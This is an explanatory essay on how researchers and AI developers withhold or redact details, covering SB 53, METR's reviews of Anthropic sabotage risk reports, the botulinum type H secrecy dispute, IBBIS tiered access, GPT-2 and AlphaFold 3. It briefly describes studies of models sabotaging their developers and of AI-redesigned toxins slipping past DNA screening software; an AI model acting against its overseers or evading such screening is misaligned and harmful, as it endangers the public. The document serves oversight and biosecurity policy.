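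As a result, the trial answered the question less directly. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do, and the models they tested date from mid-2025.

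They don't report withholding anything for safety reasons. Their statements on data and code link to the registration, the analysis plan and the analysis code, with instructions for rerunning it. The statements don't mention participants' individual results or their conversations with the AI models, and they give no reason for the omission. Privacy could explain keeping the conversations back, and so could caution, since the models had no safety filters.

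An AI company that tests a model on real pathogens can't copy all of this, because the questions themselves may be hazardous. It can still publish the number of questions, the human scores, how it checked its graders and the plan it made beforehand, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

### Marked and unmarked cuts

*Redaction* means removing passages from a document that is otherwise published. Suppose the stall group's paper contains the sentence "We placed the microphone 30 centimetres from the box", and the group decides that the distance would help cheats. It could change the sentence to "We placed the microphone near the box", and nobody would know that anything was missing. Or it could print "We placed the microphone [distance removed, would help cheats] from the box." Both versions hide the number equally well, but a reader of the second knows that the group measured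 the distance and why it was removed. She can then dispute the cut, as she could an entry in a Vaughn index, by arguing that it protects nobody because any cheat would find the right distance in an afternoon.

AI developers have three main reasons for cutting details from safety reports, and each should lead a reader to react differently.

- **Misuse.** The detail could help someone cause harm. It may have to stay secret for years, so the best that readers can hope for is a trustworthy outsider who has seen it.
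- **Spoiled tests.** Future models might learn the answers. This reason expires when the company retires the test, and the company could publish the questions then.
- **Trade secrets.** A competitor could copy the technique. The secrecy protects the company more than the public, and an outsider could examine the detail under a confidentiality agreement.

If a company leaves a detail out without a label, readers cannot tell which of these applies, or whether the company is hiding a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues give reasons not to assume the best: the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. A company hiding such data would not label it honestly, so a label is much more reliable when somebody independent has compared it with the missing text.

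### The rules in California and the European Union

California requires AI developers to label some of the cuts they make to safety reports. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, and rests partly on the argument that more information about what these models can do would benefit public trust. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains.

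A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which lets investigators compare what the developer published with what it knew if a model later causes harm.

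Martinez (2025) points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. She warns that complying could break the confidentiality agreements under which companies often license information from others. The requirement also benefits people outside the companies, since a state office may read things that the public can't.

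California law provides another possible check on redactions by barring developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who has read the full report and believes a redaction conceals such a danger can report it to the state's attorney general.

The duty to label has a large gap, though, because it applies to information that a developer redacts, and the law asks large developers only for summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that never includes its prompts or grading rules in the summary hasn't redacted them, so it doesn't have to label the omission. Most of the omissions Reed and colleagues found were of this kind. A company could therefore comply fully with California's rule on redaction and still score badly on STREAM.

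The European Union relies more on its regulator. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California requires developers to label such removals but the code does not, so readers of the summary may not know how much is missing.

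### METR's reviews of unredacted reports

Anthropic has gone further than either set of rules by letting an outside organisation read its uncut text and publish an opinion on it. On 28 October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with an internal review and one by METR. The report assessed the risk that Anthropic's models could act against their developers' intentions, without any human telling them to, and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk as very low but not negligible.

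METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall risk assessment and found the redactions justified. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, and METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to check many of the company's claims. Anthropic had also made clear which of its beliefs rested on the redacted evidence, so the public could see where the argument depended on something they couldn't read.

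METR's role was much like that of a judge who reads disputed records in private. Readers of the published text can judge whether an argument is coherent, but a reviewer who also has the full text can check whether the missing passages support the argument and whether each one is as sensitive as the company claims.

METR (2026) did this again for a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and on 12 March 2026 posted separate reviews of two versions of the report. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and the other review covers the version METR received on 3 March. Both discuss Anthropic's argument and its redactions for the public version. In both, METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

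METR needed two reviews because Anthropic had changed the report. It listed the differences between its reviews in an appendix, and promised another if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinions. Otherwise, readers could have assumed that METR's judgement applied to a text it had never seen. Readers can compare two public versions, but they can't see whether a company has rewritten a redacted passage since the review. A hash commitment to the full text would solve this if the reviewer confirmed that it matched the text she had read. The commitment would need to include a random value, because a redaction may hide only a single number, which readers could otherwise find by testing guesses against the hash.

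METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) dealt with a different danger, that AI systems might take over much of AI research. METR drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on evidence that was not public. Those notes let readers tell which conclusions they can check themselves and which they have to take on trust.

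| Who | What they could read | What they could judge |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The redacted report and METR's review | Whether the published argument holds together, and which conclusions rest on hidden evidence |
| METR | The unredacted report, some internal material and answers to its questions | Whether the hidden passages support the argument and whether the cuts are justified |
| Anthropic staff with access | The records behind the report | Whether the report describes the company's tests and safeguards accurately |

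Like the public, METR read a report that Anthropic wrote. The unredacted version includes the passages that Anthropic cut, but not a failed test or an awkward result that nobody put into the draft. METR could uncover some of these through its questions and its interview with an employee, if it knew what to ask. A developer can also limit what a reviewer may publish, so the public may not hear everything that the reviewer found.

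## Publishing methods while holding back data or materials

If an author publishes her method but withholds her data or samples, readers can scrutinize her work much more closely than if she had published only the result. They can follow each step and point out where it might have gone wrong. To find out whether it did, they need her material or an equivalent they have gathered themselves.

Suppose the stall group publishes its method but withholds its recordings. A reader notices that one assistant shook all the soft toys, and she objects that the network may have learned to recognise his gentle way of shaking. With the recordings and the network's answers, she could count how often the network classified the boxes of marbles he also shook as soft toys. Without them, she can show that the design has a weakness but not that it affected the score.

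She could also buy 500 boxes and make her own recordings, sharing out the soft toys among several assistants. This is practical because the toys are cheap and every supplier sells the same ones. She could not do it if the group had recorded something that happened only once. The bird flu researchers had altered their viruses in a laboratory, so a full description of the method could have let others recreate them. But if doctors find an unusual bacterium in one patient, describing how they found it will not give another laboratory the same bacterium.

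### A new botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that causes paralysis, is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, antibodies that block the toxin. For about 40 years scientists had recognised seven types of the toxin, A to G, told apart mainly by which antitoxin worked against each.

Stephen Arnon's group at the California Department of Public Health found that a bacterium from a sick baby made two toxins, one of them type B. The group mixed the toxins with the existing antitoxins and tested the mixtures in mice. None of the antitoxins neutralised the second toxin, so the group concluded that it was an eighth type and called it type H.

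In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery of a new botulinum toxin. They described the experiments but omitted the toxin's genetic sequence, because the authors feared that someone could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the journal made an exception and planned to publish the sequence once there was an antitoxin. One of the journal's editors knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

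The editors thought the US government had agreed to this, and their editorial said the researchers had consulted several agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. David Hooper, the deputy editor, said the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan without that approval, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that the government had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. California's health department later admitted it had wrongly told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision.

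NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* quotes one of the journal's reviewers, who had advised against the plan and warned that without the sequence the paper would have "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts." The reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky, but wanted the authors to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper had caused the 2011 dispute, suggested much the same.

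### Waiting for the strain

Government laboratories wanted the living strain even more than the sequence, so they could test whether the antitoxins in the national stockpile worked. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for it in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from several agencies, all of whom asked for the strain, according to an army scientist who was there. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote that he would "simply declare defeat" if Arnon offered only more letters and talk. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, at least two years after first asking for it and three months after the papers came out.

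Requests from researchers outside the government also failed. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for the sequence. He said even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world recognise the toxin in patients. By his account, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had worked on these toxins for 30 years, asked for the strain or the sequence and got neither. The journal's editors said they had expected the authors to share both with reputable scientists.

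Because the papers described the experiments, Johnson (2014) could still criticise them in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. He pointed out that the bacterium made far more type B toxin than type H, which made it very hard to tell which toxin had killed a mouse, and he asked whether the group had confirmed that its antitoxins worked. He also thought the published results, in which certain combinations of antitoxins protected mice, suggested that type H was a hybrid of types A and F. Rummel also suspected a hybrid, but neither could test the idea. California's health department chose not to reply to Johnson's letter.

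Once the CDC had the strain, it could test the toxin. By December 2014, its scientists had found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). That month, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration who knew of the CDC's early results published the sequence, which had been withheld since the announcement 14 months earlier.

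In June 2015, Susan Maslanka of the CDC and her colleagues reported that the toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling types A and F, and that type A antitoxin neutralised it. Their paper appeared in the same journal as the original discovery. Johnson and Rummel had been right that the toxin was a hybrid. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California group might have got a different result because it used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker, but she called this a guess.

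The researchers had planned to release the sequence once someone developed an antitoxin. The CDC eventually removed most of the reason for secrecy by testing a product the government already had. It could have begun that test in 2011 if Arnon had sent the strain when the CDC first asked.

### What the sequence and the strain would each have shown

Arnon's group withheld two things, and it is easy to blame the missing sequence for delays that the missing strain caused.

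| What others wanted to do | With the sequence only | With the strain only |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the toxin resembled known types | Compare it with published sequences | Sequence the strain first, then compare |
| Find out whether existing antitoxins worked | A specialist laboratory would first have to make the toxin | Test them directly |
| Help hospitals recognise the toxin | Design a test, perhaps from only part of the sequence | Sequence the strain first, then design a test |

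The strain was the quickest way to find out whether patients could be treated, which was the most urgent question. The sequence would have shown the resemblance to types A and F much sooner and given researchers a reason to try type A antitoxin again, but the resemblance could not prove that the antitoxin worked. Johnson said his laboratory could have made and studied the toxin if it had had the gene, so the sequence could partly have replaced the strain for a few specialists.

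A sequence is also harder to control than a strain, because it is text that someone can email to many people and never get back. A strain has to be shipped, and US law restricts dangerous ones to registered laboratories. Arnon's reasons for keeping the sequence out of a journal therefore did not justify keeping the strain from the CDC, which already worked with the other botulinum toxins.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, drew a similar distinction in a commentary published with the 2015 results. According to CIDRAP, he praised the journal for spreading the warning while removing the information that could help an attacker. He thought the authors could have distributed the strain sooner, perhaps before publication. He also objected that they withheld the sequence from everyone when they could have shared it with other researchers under confidentiality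 agreements. As a result, other scientists had to sequence the strain again.

### The discoverers' defence

The California department said it rarely discovered anything that might matter to national security, and that it "chose to proceed carefully and deliberately" because there was no immediate threat. One of its officials, Gilberto Chavez, argued in 2013 that many groups would have to work on an antitoxin, and that even partial publication would speed their work. Arnon also worried about keeping the sequence secret. In letters to the journal, he noted that anyone could request it under California's public records law, and he expected hackers to look for it. His team kept it off computer hard drives.

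These concerns were real in 2013, when the discoverers had concluded that no existing antitoxin worked, and no outside laboratory had the strain to check. David Relman, who had opposed full publication of the disputed bird flu research, thought the group had done the right thing. But his editorial warned that such secrecy could only gain time, and that withholding data "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently" would endanger research.

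Later research also supports part of the original claim. Other researchers purified the toxin and confirmed that existing antitoxins neutralised it, though with varying effectiveness. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, notes that antitoxins work much less efficiently against it than against the standard types. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) found in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that, to antibodies, most of the molecule is unlike any of the seven known types. The team, which included Arnon and another of the original discoverers, proposed the name HA for the toxin, which others had called FA. They warned that the usual dose of antitoxin might be too small for some patients.

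The California group had found an unusual toxin that mattered for treatment, but existing medicines still had some effect on it. The CDC's scientists needed the strain to correct the group's claim, whereas Fan and colleagues defended part of it with laboratory-made fragments and an inactive copy of the toxin.

### Tiered access at IBBIS

Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold sensitive data and share it with qualified researchers, perhaps with a deadline for making it public. A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 took a similar approach.

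Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the gene for something dangerous, such as the poison ricin. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues at several other organisations, examined whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software no longer recognised them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the research, explains that the software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The team worked with four DNA companies on updates that caught many more of them, and kept the project confidential until companies had widely adopted the updates.

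The data and code would let other scientists check the findings, but a customer could also use them to learn how to get a dangerous order past a company that had not updated its software. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the research, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

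Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how IBBIS controls access to the data and code, which it holds in several tiers according to hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the most critical software. A researcher who wants access has to say who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. If it approves, she signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before IBBIS sends it to her.

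The scheme also avoids two problems that made the botulinum case worse. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently, so access does not depend on one busy scientist replying to emails.

An approved researcher can rerun the code or reanalyse the data, which readers of the type H papers could not do. But she may find it hard to publish a criticism in full, because the evidence for an error may be in files she has agreed not to disclose. She would then have to ask readers to trust her, much as METR does when it comments on passages that Anthropic has removed from a report.

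IBBIS is not quite the disinterested third party Keim had in mind either. Microsoft lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the project's contributors, so the organisation that considers critics' requests also helped produce the research. This is less of a conflict than Arnon had, since a separate committee reviews each request. The committee would still be easier to judge if IBBIS regularly published the number of applicants, the number refused and the waiting times. Waiting times matter as much as refusals, because the CDC did eventually get its strain, and a count of refusals alone would miss a delay like that. Microsoft's announcement includes none of these figures.

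Even full access leaves open whether the redesigned proteins would work, because the original study was done entirely on computers. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues addressed this question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Other groups could do similar experiments without asking IBBIS for anything, although a harmless protein can't show how a particular toxin would behave.

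### Grading biological data by hazard

IBBIS handles the files from one study. In 2026 several groups proposed applying the same idea to whole classes of biological data and software, mainly because AI models can learn from them.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at higher levels. The levels are based on how much each kind of pathogen data could add to the dangerous abilities of an AI model trained on it. At level 1, for example, the people who manage the data would control access, keep logs and limit how fast users could download it. The paper supports this grading partly with early experiments in which further training on data about viruses that infect people made a model better at predicting how certain viruses behave.

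For sensitive data, the proposal recommends *trusted research environments*. These are secure computer systems where researchers run their own code on the data without taking a copy away. Somebody independent checks the results before they leave the system. Medical researchers already use such systems for patients' records. They would have suited Rummel, who wanted to compare a sequence with others and could have done that without possessing it. They are harder to use for AI, because a model trained inside the environment may retain much of what made the data dangerous, so the people who check the results would have to judge the model too.

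Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort AI tools for biology into four levels of risk. The checks on a user depend on the tool's risk level and the kind of access the user wants. Sending questions to a tool on its developer's website, for instance, gives a user less access than downloading it. They also want legitimate researchers to have fair access whatever their circumstances.

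*BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous questions about biology, recommends giving verified scientists under their institution's oversight answers that other users do not get, and removing the most dangerous material from training data altogether. It acknowledges that nobody has systematically set up the identity checks this access would require for AI and biosecurity, although other fields have them.

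Many protein designers are used to a much more open system. Before these proposals appeared, Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein design software, told the US standards agency that platforms for sharing code, data and model weights had sped up the development of new methods and brought the tools to researchers in other fields who had little computing expertise. These newcomers would probably find access controls the hardest to get through. A student at a small university may be unable to prove that she is a legitimate user, which a well-known professor can do easily. *BioTIER* also accepts that refusing harmless requests harms science.

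Grading also requires somebody to judge a danger before outsiders have examined it. In 2013 a committee could reasonably have put the type H sequence in its highest level, because the discoverers had concluded that no existing antitoxin could neutralise the toxin. By the end of 2014 the FDA considered the sequence safe enough to publish. A committee that denied everyone access in the meantime would have excluded the researchers whose work changed that assessment. A grading system therefore needs a quick way to admit sceptics and a regular date for reconsidering each grade, or a mistaken first judgement could stand for years.

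### Mammograms and patient privacy

Authors more often withhold data to protect the people it describes than to prevent an attack. In January 2020 Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that an AI system could read mammograms, X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, better than the radiologists who had originally read them. They tested it on images from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. The share of healthy women it wrongly flagged was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the original readings in the United States and 1.2 points lower in Britain. The share of cancers it missed was 9.4 points lower in the United States and 2.7 points lower in Britain.

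The paper described the method and reported the scores in detail. Researchers could apply for access to the database that supplied the British images. The American images, which one hospital system had licensed to Google for the study, were not publicly available, so readers had the least access to the data behind the largest improvements. The improvements may have been larger in the United States for innocent reasons, since only one person normally reads each mammogram there, compared with two in Britain, and the two groups of patients also differed. But outsiders could not check this explanation without the American images.

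Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a cancer researcher in Toronto, and a large group of colleagues objected in *Nature* that October. They mostly criticized the missing code and missing details of how Google had trained the system. They accepted that some images might have to stay private, but argued that the authors should then at least arrange for a few qualified, independent investigators to see the data and verify the analysis before anyone used the system on patients.

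McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and added details of their method to the original paper. They agreed that transparency mattered, but said they had to weigh it against patients' privacy and their obligations to the hospitals that had supplied the images. They also pointed to the British database, which other researchers could use.

The reply is stronger for the British results than for the American ones. A patient's privacy is a good reason not to put her X-ray on a public website, but it doesn't prevent an independent statistician from working inside a secure system and taking away only totals. A promise to release the images later would not have helped, because no later development would remove the privacy concern the way an antitoxin could remove the danger in the botulinum case. Authors in this position therefore need a lasting arrangement for outside checks.

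Researchers can also release something less revealing than the raw data. The stall group could keep its recordings and publish a table with 500 rows, each giving the true contents of a box, the network's answer and the assistant who shook it. Readers could then recount the 400 correct answers and check whether the network did unusually well on one assistant's boxes. A similar table for mammograms would list the system's scores and the women's later diagnoses, without names, dates or images. Outsiders could use it to recalculate the error rates and try other statistical methods, but not to discover that a diagnosis was wrong or that the system had relied on a mark left by one hospital's machine.

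Other teams can also collect mammograms, unlike the California strain. Many countries screen large numbers of women every year. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening supported by another company's AI system. They reported in 2023 that AI-supported screening detected at least as many cancers, with 44% fewer readings for radiologists. This is good evidence that AI can help with breast screening, and the researchers didn't need Google's data to produce it. However, it can't confirm the figures Google reported for its own system at the American hospitals.

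## Publishing methods while holding back code or model weights

A skilled reader can recreate code from a good enough description, which isn't possible with the California bacterium. With similar data and enough computing power, she can also train her own weights. An author who describes her method but withholds the code or weights is counting on this work to be slow, expensive or unreliable.

### How often people can rebuild a paper

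Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with 30 papers, the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the original authors. They ran the original code if it was shared, and wrote their own from the paper if only the data was.

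| What the authors had shared | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore succeeded at least partly with 86% of the papers that had code and 33% of those that didn't. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But authors who share code may also write clearer papers, so the code may not explain the whole gap. Partial success also required only one matching experiment out of dozens. The papers were unusually well known and predate the checklists that conferences now use to encourage sharing.

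Gundersen and colleagues often reproduced results even when the code was badly documented or incomplete. More than half of the papers described their implementation ambiguously, and readers can use even messy code to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant. Two papers came only with compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and the team reproduced neither. Two papers are too few to prove much, but they give little reason to expect that releasing only a compiled program will satisfy critics.

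An earlier study, Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), had a higher success rate without using any of the original authors' code. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and succeeded with 162 (63.5%), counting a paper as a success if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims.

Raff had advantages that the other team lacked. He had no 40-hour limit, and one paper took him four and a half years of occasional work. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described famous algorithms that other people had already explained in lecture notes. He was also the only person rebuilding them, so the rate partly measures his own skills. He never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers, and developers use such clusters to train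 today's large language models.

Help from authors seems to have mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He acknowledged that a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. If the help did make a difference, an author who withholds her code can still give trusted critics a much better chance of reproducing her work than strangers have, by choosing whom to help.

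Raff also came to doubt that papers divide neatly into those that people can rebuild and those they can't. He suggested treating a paper like a patient in a medical trial, where the paper "survives" until somebody rebuilds the work, and asking what shortens that time. This suits an author who withholds code for safety, because she needs to know how long different people would take to rebuild the work without it.

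### AI agents that rebuild papers

AI agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and correct code for hours at a time, may shorten it. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning using clarifications from the original authors but not their code. The researchers split the work into 8,316 small requirements and graded each one. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it doesn't mean the agent rebuilt one paper in five. On three of the papers, researchers with machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and an agent using OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%.

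By autumn 2026 agents had become much more capable but still failed far more often than they succeeded. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could obtain one central number from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large AI conference. It grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors had released | Papers on which the best agent obtained the number |
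|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| Data only, so the agent also had to write the code | 15% |

The gap between the first and last groups is too large to be due to chance, at least for the strongest agent, but the gap between the first two could be. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents available might do better.

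UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) did include the leading models. Its 93 tasks came mostly from fields such as chemistry, materials science and antenna design, where an agent has to operate specialist simulation software. Agents received the paper, a description of the task and the right software, but not the working solution that experts had prepared. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59%, but it reached 90%, the threshold for full success, on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent reached that threshold. The 59% can't be compared directly with the 21% from PaperBench, because the tasks and the grading differ.

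Agents do far better when they have the original code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code received the original code and data for 54 social science papers and reproduced 78% of them. Some of the code would not run on a new computer, but the agent repaired it every time. Missing code therefore still seems to hold agents back, as it does people, although the social science papers probably needed much less computing than the AI papers.

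*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also reports that every agent it tested did worse on more recent papers. It suggests this is because the models had seen less about those papers during training and because recent research uses more computing power, which makes it harder to scale down. If so, an author who withholds the code for a new finding has more protection than one would expect from the agents' average score, at least until other people start writing about the finding.

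Anyone can now use AI agents to try to reproduce papers in bulk. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to do this for every paper from that year's conference, noting that many AI papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266 of them, or 12%. They contested or reported refuting at least one claim in 23% of the papers, but some of those refutations were wrong.

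### Why the same skill helps checkers and misusers

An agent that rebuilds a system to check it leaves its user with a working copy. A misuser can give the same agent the same paper, and his task is easier because he only needs something that works well enough, whereas verifying a claim requires reproducing the published number under the original conditions. On papers with code but no weights, the strongest agent in the RECLAIM study got at least a partial result two thirds of the time, but matched the published number on only 27% of the papers. Some of the partial results might be good enough for misuse even if they can't verify the claim.

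Failure also hinders a checker more than a misuser. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent ran the experiment faithfully but did not reproduce the paper's number. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent, chance, different hardware or an error in the paper, so a checker would learn very little from such a failure. A misuser can change something and try again, and an attempt in this study cost about $12 on average.

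Detailed results help anyone rebuilding a method, because they can use the published numbers to find mistakes. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper, whereas successful agents that had to rebuild something tested it first against a reported number. Raff likewise found that papers with more tables were easier to rebuild. An author who withholds code but publishes a score for every stage of the method therefore still gives rebuilders a lot of help with debugging.

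### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper about the method but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It then released the larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
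|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported what it had learned in the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Published its final findings and a tool for detecting the model's text |

The paper described how OpenAI had collected its training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, followed that description to build their own collection, OpenWebText. They adapted another group's public code and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released the model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of that size.

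In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on models like GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. Gokaslan and Cohen were students with no previous experience building language models. On most of the standard tests they tried, their model's scores were similar to those OpenAI had reported, so their work also gave outsiders an independent check on OpenAI's paper.

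In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he too had built his own version of the full model and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He withheld it after talking to OpenAI and others. A rebuilt system isn't always as good as the original, and his copy of the smallest model was weaker than OpenAI's.

The public had no access to any version of the full model for a little over six months, and OpenAI released the original less than three months after that. By withholding its own data, OpenAI had also given the students a reason to create a public substitute. People were still downloading their dataset almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

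In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its partners had learned that people often found the text convincing and that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on alone. But when researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

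That comparison was a benefit of staging, because OpenAI could base each release decision on how people had used the previous release. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and that a determined group could build such a model without its help.

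Rebuilding has since become far cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a free program that trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for about $20. Authors who rely on the cost of training to protect a model can expect that protection to weaken every year, even if they release nothing else.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes proteins take when they join with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. The article came with a detailed outline of the algorithm but no code or weights, although *Nature* normally expects authors to share code central to their claims. Scientists could use the model only through a website.

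At first, the website allowed each user ten predictions a day, for non-commercial work only. Users could combine proteins with a short list of common molecules but could not enter their own. One of the article's main claims was that the model was better than existing tools at predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Drug researchers could not test this claim on the molecules they were working on.

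More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, arguing that science depends on others being able to evaluate, use and build on a piece of work, and that an outline and a limited website did not allow this. Roland Dunbrack, who signed the letter and had reviewed the article for the journal, said he had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The reviewers had therefore judged the model largely by its description and output.

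Google DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 specialists about the model's risks, including those to biosecurity. But Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs, so both companies also had a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. Readers could not tell how much safety and commercial interests each influenced the decision. Five days after publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, which suggests it did not think the danger would last.

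Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, about six months after the article, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. The weights had stricter terms. Scientists had to apply for them, and Google could refuse. Those it approved could not pass the weights on, use them commercially or use the model's predictions to train a similar one.

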